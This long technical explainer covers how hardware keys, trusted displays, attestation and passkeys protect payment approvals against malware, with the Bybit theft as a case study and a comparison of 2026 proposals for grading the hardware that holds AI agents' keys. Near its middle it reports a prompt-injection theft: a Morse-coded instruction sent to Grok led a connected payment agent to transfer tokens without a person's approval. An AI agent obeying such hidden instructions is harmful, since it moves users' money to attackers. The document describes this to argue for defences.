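New YubiKeys no longer leak their private keys in the way Roche found, but they still have no screen. The finance manager who presses the button has to rely on the laptop to show which payment the YubiKey is about to sign.

### Separate scales for the key and the display

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Registry* (2026) lists the codes that manufacturers use to describe their authenticators. One set of codes covers whether the key is kept in software, a TEE or a secure element. Another covers the display on which the user confirms a transaction, which may depend on privileged software, a TEE or dedicated hardware. A device with no such display gets a zero for it, even if its key is in a secure element. Touching the device is no substitute for the display, because a touch proves only that someone was present.

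A certified device can have a well-protected key but a 
poorly protected display. From L2 upwards, the authenticator has to run in an isolated environment, but the FIDO Alliance lets manufacturers put the confirmation display outside it. They only have to declare the display as privileged software and document where and how it works. A device could therefore reach L3+ even if malware that controls the operating system can redraw the display. A bank that wants to know what its customers see has to ask about the display separately.

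### The $50,000 payment with and without a screen

In the earlier example, malware redirects the $50,000 to a thief's account but shows the manager the genuine supplier. The bank now holds the altered payment. The manager reads the genuine payment on the laptop and touches a screenless key, but the laptop has sent the key a hash that covers the altered one. The key signs that hash, the signature matches the bank's record, and the bank pays the thief.

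The device has to receive the whole record, display it and calculate the hash itself. Adding a screen to a key that receives only the hash would not help, because nobody can recognise a payment from 32 random-looking bytes.

If the malware sends R′ to the device, the screen shows the thief's account number and the manager can refuse. If it sends R, the manager approves, but the bank rejects the signature because it covers R and the bank is holding R′.

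Checking the account number on the device's screen works only if the manager knows the right number from a source other than the laptop. If the agent took the number from a false invoice, the screen and the invoice will show the same wrong number.

### "What you see is what you sign"

Engineers call this goal "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). *What is WYSIWYS?*, published by the security company Cryptomathic, credits the phrase to the company's Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen in 1998. The signer should be able to trust what the screen shows and unable to sign a document that somebody has tampered with.

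*Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* (Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues) argues that "what you see is what you sign" is wrong if taken literally, because a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one of several possible representations of them.

The objection has practical consequences. Suppose the device shows the payee's name and the amount but leaves out the account number. R and R′ then look identical on a screen that no malware has touched. If Show(R) is what the screen displays for record R, the device needs

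Show(R) ≠ Show(R′) whenever R and R′ differ in a way that matters to the approver.

Somebody has to decide in advance which details the approver needs to see. For a bank transfer, the payee, account number, amount and currency are probably enough. Such a list is much harder to draw up for a change to a live computer system.

### Which channels a person needs

*A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) shows when a person can communicate securely with a server through a compromised computer. Its model has four parties: the person, a trusted device, the computer and the server. An attacker controls the computer, so every link to or from it is insecure, but the other links are secure. The person can read, compare, remember and make up messages, but cannot do cryptography without help.

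Suppose the person wants to send a message of their own choice, and the server must be able to tell that it is genuine. Basin and colleagues proved that this is possible if and only if three conditions hold:

- There is some route from the person to the server, which may pass through the compromised computer.
- The person and the device have a direct link in at least one direction.
- Information can both enter and leave the device.

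The direct link can run either way, so the person can read from the device or type into it. Basin and colleagues give an example in which the device has a small display and shares a secret k with the server. Applied to the manager's payment m, it works as follows:

1. The manager types m into the laptop, which passes it to the device.
2. The device displays m together with a code, h(k, m), which it calculates by hashing the secret and the payment.
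3. If m is correct, the manager copies the code into the laptop.
4. The bank calculates the code for the payment it received and accepts the payment only if the two codes match.

If the malware changes the payment, the code no longer matches. The researchers checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. The device does not need a button, because the manager consents by copying the code.

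A device with a keypad and no display could also work. The manager would type the account number and amount directly into it, and the device would sign what it received.

A screenless security key doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. A touch is a direct link from the person to the device, but the theorem assumes that a link can carry a whole message. A touch can only signal "yes", so the manager can't use it to tell the device which payment they are approving.

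Secrecy is harder than authenticity. To send a secret message of their own choice, the person has to enter it into the trusted device, and the device needs a route to the server. In the small-display example, malware can therefore read every payment, though it cannot change any. Most companies would accept that lack of secrecy for supplier invoices.

Even a sheet of paper can serve as the trusted device if the person only has to choose from a fixed list. Basin and colleagues give the example of internet voting, where the election authority posts each voter a sheet with a secret code beside each candidate. A bank could likewise post the manager a sheet of one-time codes for the company's regular suppliers. Malware that sees the code for one supplier cannot use it to work out the code for another. The sheet would therefore stop malware from switching the supplier, which a screenless key allows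 however good its chip is. The codes would not protect the amount, and the sheet would not work for a new supplier.

These results assume an honest device and a person who follows the steps correctly. Basin, Radomirovic and Schmid (2016), in *Modeling human errors in security protocols*, later modelled people who make mistakes.

### How passkeys lost their payment display

The first version of W3C's passkey standard had an optional extension, txAuthSimple, for showing text on the authenticator's own display. W3C dropped it from the second version. Lundberg (2021) explained that representatives of the major browsers had no plans to support it, and an authenticator can't show text that the browser doesn't forward. Rusnak (2021) called the removal "a great shame", because FIDO2 devices with displays already existed.

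Banks have asked for the feature back. In *FIDO2* (2025), the German Banking Industry Committee, which speaks for associations that represent about 1,700 banks, objects that CTAP, the protocol between host and authenticator, delivers only a hash of the transaction data, so customers cannot check the details on the device. It wants the host to send the full data, and the device to display them and include its own hash of the displayed data in its reply. This arrangement defeats the malware in the $50,000 example. The committee considers FIDO2 unusable for online banking until this changes, because European payment rules require an authentic display.

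A bank can tie a passkey signature to a payment by deriving the challenge from the payment details. The French technology company Thales sells a system in which the server creates the challenge by combining the date, amount, currency and beneficiary with a random value. The signature then covers the payment details the server used, but the application on the host displays them to the user, so malware that controls the application can show false ones.

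With W3C's Secure Payment Confirmation, the browser displays the payee and amount in its own window and adds them to the client data that the authenticator signs, so even a key without a screen can be used. This prevents a malicious web page from showing one amount and charging another, but it doesn't protect against malware that controls the browser.

Lindemann (2024), in *Revised txAuthSimple extension*, points out that this covers only payments, leaving no way to approve something like sharing health data. The proposal would let either the browser or the authenticator display a text, and tell the relying party which one did. Lindemann argues that browser displays are reasonable on phones because malicious apps there cannot easily infect other apps. This argument is much weaker for a laptop on which an agent can run commands.

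### Who controls the pixels and the button

Protected Confirmation has been available on some phones since Android 9. Android's *Protected Confirmation* describes two programs in the TEE. One draws the message on the screen and issues a token when the user approves it. The other, KeyMint, signs with certain keys only if it receives that token. The user approves by pressing the power button twice, according to Nok Nok's *Android Protected Confirmation and FIDO*.

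The design is meant to work even if an attacker controls Android's kernel, and Android's *Protected confirmation implementation* sets detailed rules for phone makers:

- No component that the kernel controls may drive a wire connected to the confirmation button. Otherwise, malware could produce a press electrically.
- The prompt must ignore all input for at least the first second after it starts, so that the user has a chance to react if it appears unexpectedly.
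- The screen must not rotate, because rotation could put the buttons in misleading places.
- Notifications must not cover the message, and an incoming call that interrupts the prompt cancels it.
- If the whole message doesn't fit on the screen, the phone must cancel the transaction.

The bank has to check the part of the signed reply that the user saw. An app can attach extra data to the message, and the signature covers both, but the user sees only the message. Suppose the manager approves "Pay $50,000 to Northfield Supplies" while malware has put the thief's account number in the extra data. If the bank takes the account number from the extra data, it will pay the thief. Android therefore warns that the bank must never assume the two parts agree.

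Johnson's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation* announced that Android was retiring the feature because it was expensive for phone makers and few developers had adopted it. Each phone model needed its own display code in the TEE. Johnson admitted that the more common alternative, a key that requires a fingerprint or PIN, is less secure.

Android later reversed the deprecation. OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* gives the reason as "fix inadvertent partial deprecation", which does not suggest that more manufacturers had adopted the feature. Android's *ConfirmationPrompt*, a developer reference page updated in February 2026, has no deprecation notice. But phone makers can still leave the feature out, and it may not work while accessibility services, such as a screen reader, are running. A bank can use Protected Confirmation where it is available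 but cannot count on customers having it.

Apple designed recent iPhones with a physical connection from a button to the Secure Enclave so that even the kernel cannot fake a press. Apple Pay uses this connection when the owner of a phone with face recognition double-presses the side button to pay. But the operating system still draws the payment details, so malware with full control of the phone might show false details and wait for the owner to press the button.

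Hardware wallets show what is being signed and take the owner's confirmation on a separate device. In Ledger's current design, the secure element drives the screen directly, so malware on the computer cannot change what it shows. Other wallets, such as the Trezor Safe 3, use a general-purpose microcontroller for the screen and buttons, and someone who replaces that chip's software can change what the owner sees.

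| Design | Who controls the pixels | Who controls the button | What malware can do if it controls the host's operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key without a screen | The host | The key | Obtain a real touch for a false payment |
| FIDO display in privileged software | Privileged software, usually on the host | The authenticator | Change the text |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | The browser | The authenticator | Change the browser's window |
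| Apple Pay | The operating system | The Secure Enclave | Change the details, but not fake the press |
| Android Protected Confirmation | The TEE | The TEE | Block the prompt, but not change it |
| Ledger hardware wallet | The secure element | The wallet | Send a false payment, which the screen shows |

The last two designs are the strongest against malware, but an error in the TEE's software would undermine Android's. A button press proves only that somebody pressed the button, so Ledger overstates its value by describing it as proof that a person "reviewed and authorized the action". People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them, and some requests are impossible to read.

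### Bybit: $1.5 billion and no stolen key

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet contract, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that releases funds only when enough authorised people sign. The signers used hardware wallets, and the thieves did not extract a key from any of them.

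Bybit was making what looked like a routine transfer between two of its own wallets. Ben Zhou, its chief executive and the last to sign, wrote the same day that all the signers had seen the correct destination on a page at the genuine web address of Safe, which supplied the wallet software. But the message they signed changed the program that controlled Bybit's wallet.

Safe later reported that the attackers had compromised a developer's computer. Investigators working for Bybit found that the attackers had used this access to alter the code of Safe's website in ways that affected only particular wallets, including Bybit's. The altered page showed the signers one transaction and sent their hardware wallets another. The attackers removed the altered code about two minutes after the theft.

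Each hardware wallet had its own screen, which the website could not control. But the devices showed the request as technical data, not as a readable sentence such as "replace the program that controls this wallet". Approving data that the device does not show in readable form is called blind signing. The signers had to rely on the website to learn what the request meant, so they were little better off than a manager with a key that has no screen.

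The signatures were valid, so Bybit's wallet contract accepted the change, and better chips would not have prevented that. The new program then let the thieves withdraw everything without asking the signers again.

### Making the request readable

The usual remedy for blind signing is readable signing, which the cryptocurrency industry calls clear signing. The device translates the data into words and numbers before the owner approves it. Ethereum already had a format, EIP-712, that divides a message into named fields. In 2024 Ledger proposed ERC-7730, a common format for files that specify how to display those fields and the instructions people send to contracts. A wallet can use such a file to display the raw number 50000000000 as "50,000 USDC" (USDC is a digital currency pegged to the dollar).

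The file a device uses to translate instructions has to apply to one particular contract. In the Bybit theft, the attackers' own contract contained a harmful instruction with the same name and format as an ordinary "transfer". A device that translated instructions by name alone might have displayed the theft as a transfer. If it had also recognised that the contract was unknown, it could have warned the signers or refused to continue.

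Somebody also has to write and check these description files. A false description would show false information on a screen that the owner has good reason to trust. If a contract has no description, the device must either refuse to sign or allow blind signing. Owners who often need new contracts will be tempted to choose blind signing.

By 2026, wallet makers were offering the same kind of screen for approving what agents do. With Ledger's Agent Intents, scheduled for the third quarter, an agent proposes an action and its owner reviews it on the device. Ledger cites a May 2026 theft to support its case. An attacker hid a Morse code instruction in a message to the chatbot Grok, which decoded it, and a connected payment agent then sent the attacker tokens worth about $174,000 without needing a person's approval. A trusted screen could have shown the amount and destination in a line or two, so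 it would probably have stopped this theft if someone had read it.

Foundation's *The Missing AI Layer Is Not Security. It's Authority* (2026) proposes extending trusted displays well beyond payments. Foundation makes hardware wallets and stands to gain from this, but it is right that security keys don't show what they approve. In one example, an agent prepares a software release, and a person approves it after reading the version, destination, risk level and work ticket on a separate device.

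All four items would fit on a small screen, but they would not tell the approver what the software does. The version is normally a long identifier that specifies the exact code without describing it. The risk level is a judgement, and if the agent supplied it, the device would display the agent's assessment of its own work. An approver would have to read the code elsewhere, probably on the host, and then use the device to check that the identifier matches.

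Long lists cause a similar problem. If the agent prepares 40 supplier payments, the device can show either 40 screens, which few people will read carefully, or a total, which would not reveal a changed account number. Android requires the whole message to fit on one screen, which at least prevents anyone from hiding a payment at the bottom of a list.

Approvers may also consent before the payment details exist. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, notes that agents may act through interfaces a person never sees, using consent the person gave in advance. The FIDO Alliance is developing specifications for payments made by agents, using contributions from Google and Mastercard. The finance manager might approve a rule such as "up to $50,000 a month to these six suppliers". A small screen can display that rule clearly, but the manager would no longer see each payment, so the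 bank would have to check every payment against the rule.

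## How can a service tell which tier signed?

A bank that accepts only secure elements for large payments has to find out whether the finance manager's key is in one. It can't tell from the signature, because a key in a file and a key in a secure element produce signatures of the same form, and the bank checks both with the same calculation.

A service can tell which tier signed by checking an attestation, a signed statement about where a key is held. The device signs this statement with a second key, which the manufacturer vouches for. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*, older versions of Android accepted whatever the phone's key-storage software reported about its hardware, and a remote server had no reliable way to check. Android 7.0 introduced key attestation to fix this.

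### Enrolling a FIDO device

With passkeys, attestation takes place once, when the manager enrols the device.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer installs an attestation private key in the device, along with a certificate, which is a signed statement of whom or what the matching public key belongs to. The manufacturer's root key vouches for that certificate, usually through an intermediate key, and the result is a chain of certificates.
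2. At enrolment, the bank sends a fresh challenge.
3. The device creates a key pair for the bank. It puts the new public key into the authenticator data, together with the flags and a 128-bit number, the AAGUID, that identifies the make and model.
4. The device signs this with its attestation key:

   a = Sign(attestation private key, authenticator data ‖ hash of client data)

5. The host passes everything to the bank, which checks the challenge and the signature and follows the certificates up to a root it trusts.
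6. The bank looks up the model in a list and compares the entry with its own policy.

The client data contain the challenge, so nobody can reuse an attestation from an earlier enrolment. The authenticator data contain the new public key, so malware can't attach a genuine attestation to a software key of its own.

W3C warns that the model number proves nothing without the signature, because any program can send the number of a well-known security key. Some devices sign the statement with the new key itself, which is called self-attestation. The security company SandboxAQ rates this as little better than no attestation in *To attest or not to attest, this is the question*, because a dishonest device can make any statement about itself.

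### The list of models

For step 6, most relying parties can use the FIDO Metadata Service, a signed file that describes authenticator models. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Metadata Statement* (2025) defines the format of each description. An entry can show how the model protects keys, its certification level, and which root certificates the bank should accept for it.

Some entries have been checked more than others. Under the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Metadata Requirements* (2026), the Alliance's own secretariat evaluates the mandatory fields for L1 devices, and an accredited laboratory evaluates them for devices at L2 and above.

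### Android's security-level field

Android's attestation describes the individual key as well as the hardware. One certificate in the chain lists the key's properties, including its Android security level. A-SIT Plus, an Austrian security company, publishes a checklist for servers that also covers the app that made the key, the phone's start-up state, the age of its security updates and the conditions on using the key. The bank can check those conditions to confirm that the manager's key requires a fingerprint for every signature.

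According to Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, the app must send the certificates to a separate server, because a compromised phone could falsify the result of its own check. The server must also verify that the certificate chain leads to Google's root certificate, because some old phones produce a similar-looking chain in software, signed with a key that anyone can read in Android's published source code.

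A subtler mistake is to read the wrong certificate in the chain. An attacker with a genuine attested key may be able to use it to sign one more certificate that falsely describes a software key, and the chain would still lead to Google's root. The server should therefore trust only the description nearest the root, which the secure hardware issued.

### What attestation leaves out

Attestation covers the hardware, the model and sometimes the settings of the key, but it usually doesn't show whether the host is currently compromised. An Android attestation includes the phone's start-up state when the attestation was produced, but malware may infect the phone later. A USB key cannot examine the laptop it is plugged into.

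The attestation does not identify the approver, since it would look the same if a colleague had enrolled the device. The metadata may show that a model has a trusted display, but it does not record what the display showed before a particular payment.

W3C points out that attestation also can't prove that the enrolled key came from the device the user intended. Suppose a thief buys the same model of security key as the finance manager. While the manager enrols, malware on the laptop sends the bank the public key and attestation from the thief's device instead. Both are genuine, so every check succeeds, and the thief can approve payments. The manager's own device will fail the next time it is used without the malware interfering, which might expose the fraud, though possibly too late.

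The bank can avoid this by not enrolling devices through the manager's laptop. In one W3C example, an employer posts each employee a security key with the passkey already on it and sends a temporary PIN by another route.

### Leaked attestation keys

An attacker who extracts an attestation key can write a program that passes off any software key as a hardware one. The attestation key can come from any phone of a type the service accepts, so the attacker doesn't need the manager's phone. Researchers have also forged attestations from TEEs in servers.

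Android made such leaks more damaging by using the same key in many phones. Barnes and Willden (2019) explain in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* that makers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install a batch key from Google in each one at the factory. Some keys have since leaked. According to Android Developers, Google finds them through analysis of attestations in use, posts on social media and other public sites, and reports from researchers. It then adds their certificates to a public revocation list, typically within several days.

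Those days matter for a key that can release $50,000, because a forged attestation passes every check until the certificate is on the list. Google may also wait longer if it can safely give the affected phones new keys, and it considers how many phones a revocation would affect. The bank should therefore check the certificates at enrolment, keep them, and check them again against later versions of the list.

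Revoking a phone's factory key also hurts owners who did nothing wrong. XDA Developers' *Google's Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* describes how they could lose access to protected content.

Google's remedy is remote key provisioning, in which phones receive their attestation certificates from Google over the internet instead of having a key programmed in at the factory. Google can then revoke one phone without affecting the rest. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only this method, and Android Developers states that key leaks affect only the older method. An attacker who breaks into a phone's TEE might still misuse that phone's attestation key, but the damage should end when Google revokes it. Older phones with factory keys remain in use, so a bank that refused them all would turn away many customers.

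The bank also has to keep its trusted root certificates up to date. Google began issuing certificates under a new root in February 2026, and remotely provisioned phones were due to use only that root by 10 April. A server that trusts only the old root will reject genuine new phones. The FIDO Alliance (2026) also changed the root for its metadata file in August, with a transitional certificate that expires in March 2029.

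### Certified models that turn out to be weaker

Attestation can prove which model the manager has, but that model may be weaker than its certificate suggests. A YubiKey with the EUCLEAK flaw is still genuine, and it gives the same attestation as it did before the flaw was discovered.

The Metadata Service can add a status report to a model's entry at any time. Four statuses indicate serious failures: user verification can be bypassed, an attestation key has been compromised, an attacker can extract user keys remotely, or an attacker can extract them with the device in hand. Frank, a developer who was testing a server with the FIDO Alliance's conformance tools, reports that a server must reject models with any of these four statuses to pass. The FIDO Alliance has since added a "retired" status for models that it no longer recommends or whose makers no longer support them.

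A status report helps with devices already enrolled only if the bank rechecks them. Duboucher (2022), in *MDS Validations during Authentication*, advises services to download the metadata about once a day and update the rating of every registered device. To do this, the bank must have recorded each device's model, but W3C makes storing the attestation optional. A bank that didn't keep it may not know which customers to warn.

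Firmware versions complicate this, since YubiKeys have the EUCLEAK flaw only if their firmware is older than 5.7. W3C lets manufacturers put the firmware version in the attestation certificate but doesn't require it. If a manufacturer leaves it out and gives the fixed version the same model number, the bank has to accept both versions or reject both.

### Counterfeit devices

A counterfeiter can copy a security key's case and packaging, and the fake would work normally for years even though the counterfeiter knows its keys. It would fail at step 5 because it would not have the manufacturer's attestation key. Zaky, Wiseman and colleagues (2024), in *FIDO Attestation*, list protection against substitute devices as one of attestation's main uses. Attestation protects only customers of services that ask for it.

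It also works better against imitations than against altered originals, such as the modified Trezor Safe 3 that still passed its authenticity check.

### Passkeys that move between devices

Apple, Google and some password managers copy many people's passkeys across devices through a cloud account, so someone who loses a phone can still log in.

A service can't assume that these synced passkeys will stay in one hardware tier. The manager might create a passkey on a phone with a secure element and use it next month on a laptop that keeps it in software. The bank may have good evidence about the phone but none about the laptop, and it can't know which devices the manager will add later. Zaky and colleagues note that synced passkeys did not provide attestation when they wrote.

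The bank can identify the kind of passkey from two flags in the authenticator data. The device permanently sets the backup eligibility (BE) flag when it creates the key, but the backup state (BS) flag can change from one signature to the next.

| BE | BS | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The passkey is bound to one device |
| 1 | 0 | The passkey can be copied but has no backup at present |
| 1 | 1 | The passkey can be copied and has a backup |
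| 0 | 1 | Not allowed |

For large payments the bank should check BE, because a passkey with BE = 1 and BS = 0 may be on a single phone now but could later be copied to other devices.

BE = 0 alone does not prove that the key cannot be copied, because the authenticator sets the flag itself and a program can falsely report 0 while keeping the key in a file. The bank also needs an attestation that the authenticator is a model it trusts to set the flag correctly.

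The FIDO Alliance has begun to describe synced passkeys in its metadata. In May 2026 it added a key-protection type called "sync_fabric" and an attestation type called "none", and in September it fixed the metadata service so that credential managers could add their own entries. A bank can now look up how a listed credential manager stores passkeys, but without attestation it can't prove that a given passkey came from that manager.

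### The privacy objection

If every device had its own attestation certificate, any two websites could compare certificates and discover that they had the same customer. The finance manager's bank, employer and pharmacy could link their records this way, even though each site has a different passkey. For this reason, the FIDO Alliance's *The Truth About Attestation* tells manufacturers to use one attestation key per model. It describes engineers who had otherwise excellent products but had made a separate key for every device.

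In batch attestation, at least 100,000 devices share a key, so a website can verify that the manager has one of these devices but can't identify which one.

Larger batches give more privacy, but a leaked key then affects more devices. In a W3C discussion, Ackermann gave the example of a manufacturer that puts the same key in ten million devices. If one device were compromised, all ten million would have to be revoked. With batches of 100,000, the same leak would affect 1% as many people. Lindemann also wanted an upper limit, perhaps of a few million, because a widely shared key is a more attractive target.

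Langley, a Google engineer, reported finding security keys whose manufacturers appeared to have ignored the minimum, and said that Chrome would probably replace their certificates with random ones. This protects the owner from tracking but also removes the bank's evidence of which tier signed.

Other designs try to avoid the trade-off. Lindemann preferred a mathematical method that gives each device its own attestation key while hiding which device signed. W3C's current list of attestation types doesn't include it. Apple issues a new certificate for each passkey. The Janssen Project's *Platform Authenticator Support* explains that the issuing server receives only the new public key and a hash, and stores neither. Websites then have no shared certificate to compare, but users have to trust Apple to keep nothing.

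Employers have a better reason to identify devices than shops do. The FIDO Alliance forbids consumer products from using attestation that identifies the individual device, but allows it in devices sold directly to companies for their staff. If the manufacturer in the $50,000 example ran its own approval service, it could check each enrolling device against the ones it had bought and reject a thief's security key, even one of the same model.

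### Accept, ask for a stronger device, or refuse

Commercial login services already let companies choose how strict to be about attestation. Ping Identity's *PingOne Platform APIs* lists settings for not requesting attestation, recording it without acting on it, accepting only certified devices, and accepting only named models. Certification alone doesn't show that a key is held in hardware, because FIDO certification starts at L1, which is open to software keys.

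Some AI companies now have hardware rules too. OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys from members of its programme for cybersecurity work (Chong, 2026, *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*). To know whether people are following such a rule, a service needs attestation or control over which devices it hands out.

Suppose the bank approves payments of $20,000 or more only if the key is bound to one device and has a valid attestation. A FIDO device must also be certified at L2 or above and have no report of compromise. An Android key must also be at the trusted-environment or StrongBox level and require a fingerprint for every signature, and the phone's security updates must be less than 90 days old.

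| What the manager enrols | What the bank finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| USB security key | Valid attestation, L2, BE = 0, no reports of compromise | Accept |
| Synced passkey | BE = 1, no attestation | Ask for a stronger device; allow logins and small payments |
| Unknown device with the model number of an L3+ key | No attestation | Ask for a stronger device |
| Phone with a StrongBox key | Valid attestation, but updates 14 months old | Ask the manager to update the phone and enrol a new key, or use another device |
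| Phone with a trusted-environment key | A revoked certificate in the chain | Refuse |
| USB security key | An attestation signature that does not match the challenge | Refuse and investigate |

The bank treats missing evidence more leniently than bad evidence because many honest customers have devices that provide no attestation. The phone with the revoked certificate probably has an honest owner too, but the bank can't distinguish that owner from someone using the leaked key. It should refuse the phone and invite the manager to enrol another device. A-SIT Plus recommends recording a specific reason for each decision, which helps the bank's staff explain the refusal.

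When the $50,000 payment arrives months later, the bank checks what it stored at enrolment against the latest metadata, without repeating the attestation. If the USB key's model now has a report of remote key compromise, malware may already have copied the private key, so the bank should suspend the USB key at once. If the report is of physical compromise, a thief would first need the device, so the bank could reasonably lower the manager's limit to $5,000 and hold this payment until a replacement arrives.

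## Why do proposals for AI agents rank the hardware differently?

Attestation can show the bank what protects the finance manager's key. The bank may also want to know which program is requesting the payment. In 2026, several designers proposed giving each agent its own key and grading the hardware that protects it, but their scales don't follow the FIDO Alliance's order. Ganesan ranks dedicated security chips below server processors whose makers don't claim that they stop physical attacks. Drake's *Agent Identity Registry System* (2026) puts firmware TPMs in the top group and Apple's Secure Enclave in a lower one.

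The rankings differ because the designers have different attackers in mind. The FIDO Alliance ranks secure elements highest because it considers who could extract a key from a captured device. Ganesan is more concerned that someone will alter the agent's code, and Drake is more concerned that someone will create thousands of agent identities for almost nothing.

### Two keys behind one payment

Suppose the manufacturer moves its invoice agent from the finance manager's laptop to a rented cloud server. Under Ganesan's design, the agent's request for the $50,000 payment reaches the bank with two signatures. The agent's key signs a record of the payment to show which enrolled agent made the request, and the manager's passkey signs a hash of that record to approve the payment.

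A separate program holds the agent's key, so the language model can never read it. That program signs only what the agent's mandate allows. The manager signs the mandate in advance, and it lists the permitted services and actions and gives an expiry date. It could allow small payments with only the agent's signature but require the manager's approval for large ones.

Theft of the manager's key is usually worse than theft of the agent's, because the thief could approve payments instead of only proposing them in the agent's name. Yet Ganesan's levels grade only the agent's key and the machine the agent runs on. For the manager, Ganesan recommends a passkey bound to one device but sets no minimum. The manager could therefore approve a request at the highest level using a synced passkey stored in software on a laptop.

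Drake's registry doesn't grade approvals either. It gives autonomous programs a permanent identity, and Drake designed it to work without any human operator.

### Ganesan's levels: who could alter the agent?

Ganesan defines four assurance levels (AL).

| Level | Protection for the agent's key | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 | A TEE that also isolates the agent's code and reports which code it is running | Servers with AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX, AWS Nitro or Arm CCA |
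| AL2 | Dedicated secure hardware, with the agent running as ordinary software outside it | TPM, Apple's Secure Enclave, Android StrongBox |
| AL1 | An operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or only an identity that the cloud provider vouches for | – |
| AL0 | None beyond ordinary software | Key in a file |

The reason for this order is an attacker who controls the cloud server's software image, the packaged copy of the operating system and programs that the server loads. This attacker might add a few lines to the invoice agent that replace one supplier's account number. If the agent's key were in a TPM, the altered agent could still get a signature from the TPM, and the bank would receive a valid request even though nobody had extracted the key.

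At AL3, the hardware hashes the software as it loads and puts the hash, called a measurement, in a signed attestation. A key service compares this measurement with the expected one and releases the agent's key only if they match. An altered agent has a different hash, so it never receives the key.

A measurement identifies the program but does not cover the text the program reads. If a false invoice misleads the genuine agent, the measurement is still correct and the agent still has its key. Ganesan relies on the mandate and the manager's approval to limit the damage, and both would work equally well at AL2.

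The levels also ignore differences that matter greatly if a device is stolen. AMD's firmware TPM, from which researchers extracted the stored secrets with cheap equipment, gets AL2, the same level as a StrongBox chip. This is consistent with Ganesan's exclusion of physical attacks.

### Why laptops stop at AL2

Ganesan expects the design to usually reach AL2 at best on a developer's own machine. The TPM or Secure Enclave can keep the key from being copied, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program requested a signature. Ganesan's signing program therefore checks whether it started the requesting program. Malware with administrator rights can defeat this check.

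The password-manager company 1Password has the same problem. Culea (2026), in *Delegated authority, running locally*, describes a design where an application the user already trusts holds a key in the Secure Enclave or TPM. Each time the agent needs a credential, the application uses the operating system to check who published the agent's code and whether the code signature is valid. It then issues a credential that lasts at most ten minutes. Culea accepts that this check is weaker than proof from hardware, and calls the full design aspirational. 1Password has put the first parts into a product for Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

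Unlike a server, a laptop usually has its user sitting in front of it, so the application can ask them to confirm a sensitive step with a passkey. Culea treats this confirmation as the strongest protection available on a laptop. An agent on a cloud server has to reach its approver some other way, and Ganesan's design sends the request to the approver's own device.

### Drake's tiers: what does another identity cost?

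Many online services limit each account's activity, such as how many emails it can send per hour. A person who can create accounts freely can get around the limit by creating more, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Agents make this easy because one program can generate thousands of software keys in seconds and present each as a different agent.

Drake's answer is to make each identity in the top tiers use up a physical device. The draft has five tiers:

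- **Sovereign:** a TPM, either a separate chip or firmware, that its manufacturer has certified.
- **Portable:** a smart card or security token that can prove its individual serial number.
- **Enclave:** a key in a hardware enclave such as Apple's.
- **Virtual:** a key that a cloud provider protects, or a TPM that the provider simulates in software.
- **Declared:** a software key.

Drake puts the sovereign and portable tiers in the highest group, enclave and virtual in the middle, and declared at the bottom. If an accepted token cost $50, 10,000 portable identities would cost a spammer $500,000, while 10,000 declared identities would cost almost nothing.

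To enrol a TPM, a company called a registrar carries out these steps:

1. It checks the manufacturer's certificate for the TPM's endorsement key, a key that stays with the chip.
2. It has the TPM prove that the agent's new signing key is inside the same chip.
3. It hashes the endorsement key to produce a fingerprint of the chip.
4. It sends the fingerprint to a central registry, which refuses the enrolment if that chip already backs another identity.

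A TPM can hold several certified keys, so every registrar has to use the same key. Otherwise, the owner could obtain one identity per key. The registry also reserves each fingerprint permanently, even after the agent shuts down, so someone who buys a used laptop may be unable to use its TPM for a new identity in the top group.

The Secure Enclave ranks lower because its owner can create many keys in it, and the registrar cannot tell when two of them came from the same device. The TPM ranks higher mainly because the registry can limit each chip to one identity, not because its keys are hard to extract. Drake describes the extraction resistance of both kinds of TPM as strong, which overstates it for AMD's firmware version. But even a thief who copied a TPM's keys could impersonate only that one agent, because the registry would still refuse to give the same chip a second identity.

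The enclave tier is also weak because a registrar may accept an agent's unverified claim that its key is in an enclave if the platform offers no suitable attestation. Drake's registrar does this for Apple devices. An agent with a software key could make the same claim, so Drake warns services not to treat this tier as proof that a key resists extraction.

Counting devices also conflicts with privacy. Drake's registry has to recognise each device, which batch attestation prevents websites from doing. The same YubiKey can conceal which unit it is when the manager enrols a passkey, then reveal its serial number when it enrols an agent. Drake requires the registry to keep the fingerprints out of its public answers.

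None of this helps the bank much with the $50,000 payment. The bank already knows the manufacturer, and a fraudster needs only one false request to succeed. Scarcity is more useful to a service that deals with strangers. For example, MailPal, an email service for agents that Drake also runs, sets different sending limits for different tiers. A service that relies on the tiers also has to trust the registrar, because a dishonest registrar could invent fingerprints for devices that don't exist.

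### The same hardware in three orders

The table shows where each kind of hardware falls on the three scales. The FIDO levels for firmware TPMs and the Secure Enclave are the nearest equivalents. The L3+ entries apply only with an outside certificate.

| | FIDO Alliance | Agent Authenticator | Registry draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat that decides the top place | Physical theft | Altered agent code | Mass-produced identities |
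| Smart card with a secure element | L3+ | AL2 | Portable (top group) |
| Separate TPM chip | L3+ | AL2 | Sovereign (top group) |
| Firmware TPM | L2 | AL2 | Sovereign (top group) |
| Apple's Secure Enclave | L2+ | AL2 | Enclave (middle group) |
| Server TEE that runs the agent | None, because the FIDO Alliance excludes cloud services | AL3 | Enclave or virtual (middle group) |
| Software key | L1 | AL0 | Declared (bottom group) |
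| Standing | Working certification programme | Paper by one independent researcher | Individual Internet-Draft |

The documents differ in status as well as content. Manufacturers can have products certified to FIDO levels today. Ganesan's paper, from November 2026, informally analyses the security of a design that nobody has fully built, so it contains no measurements.

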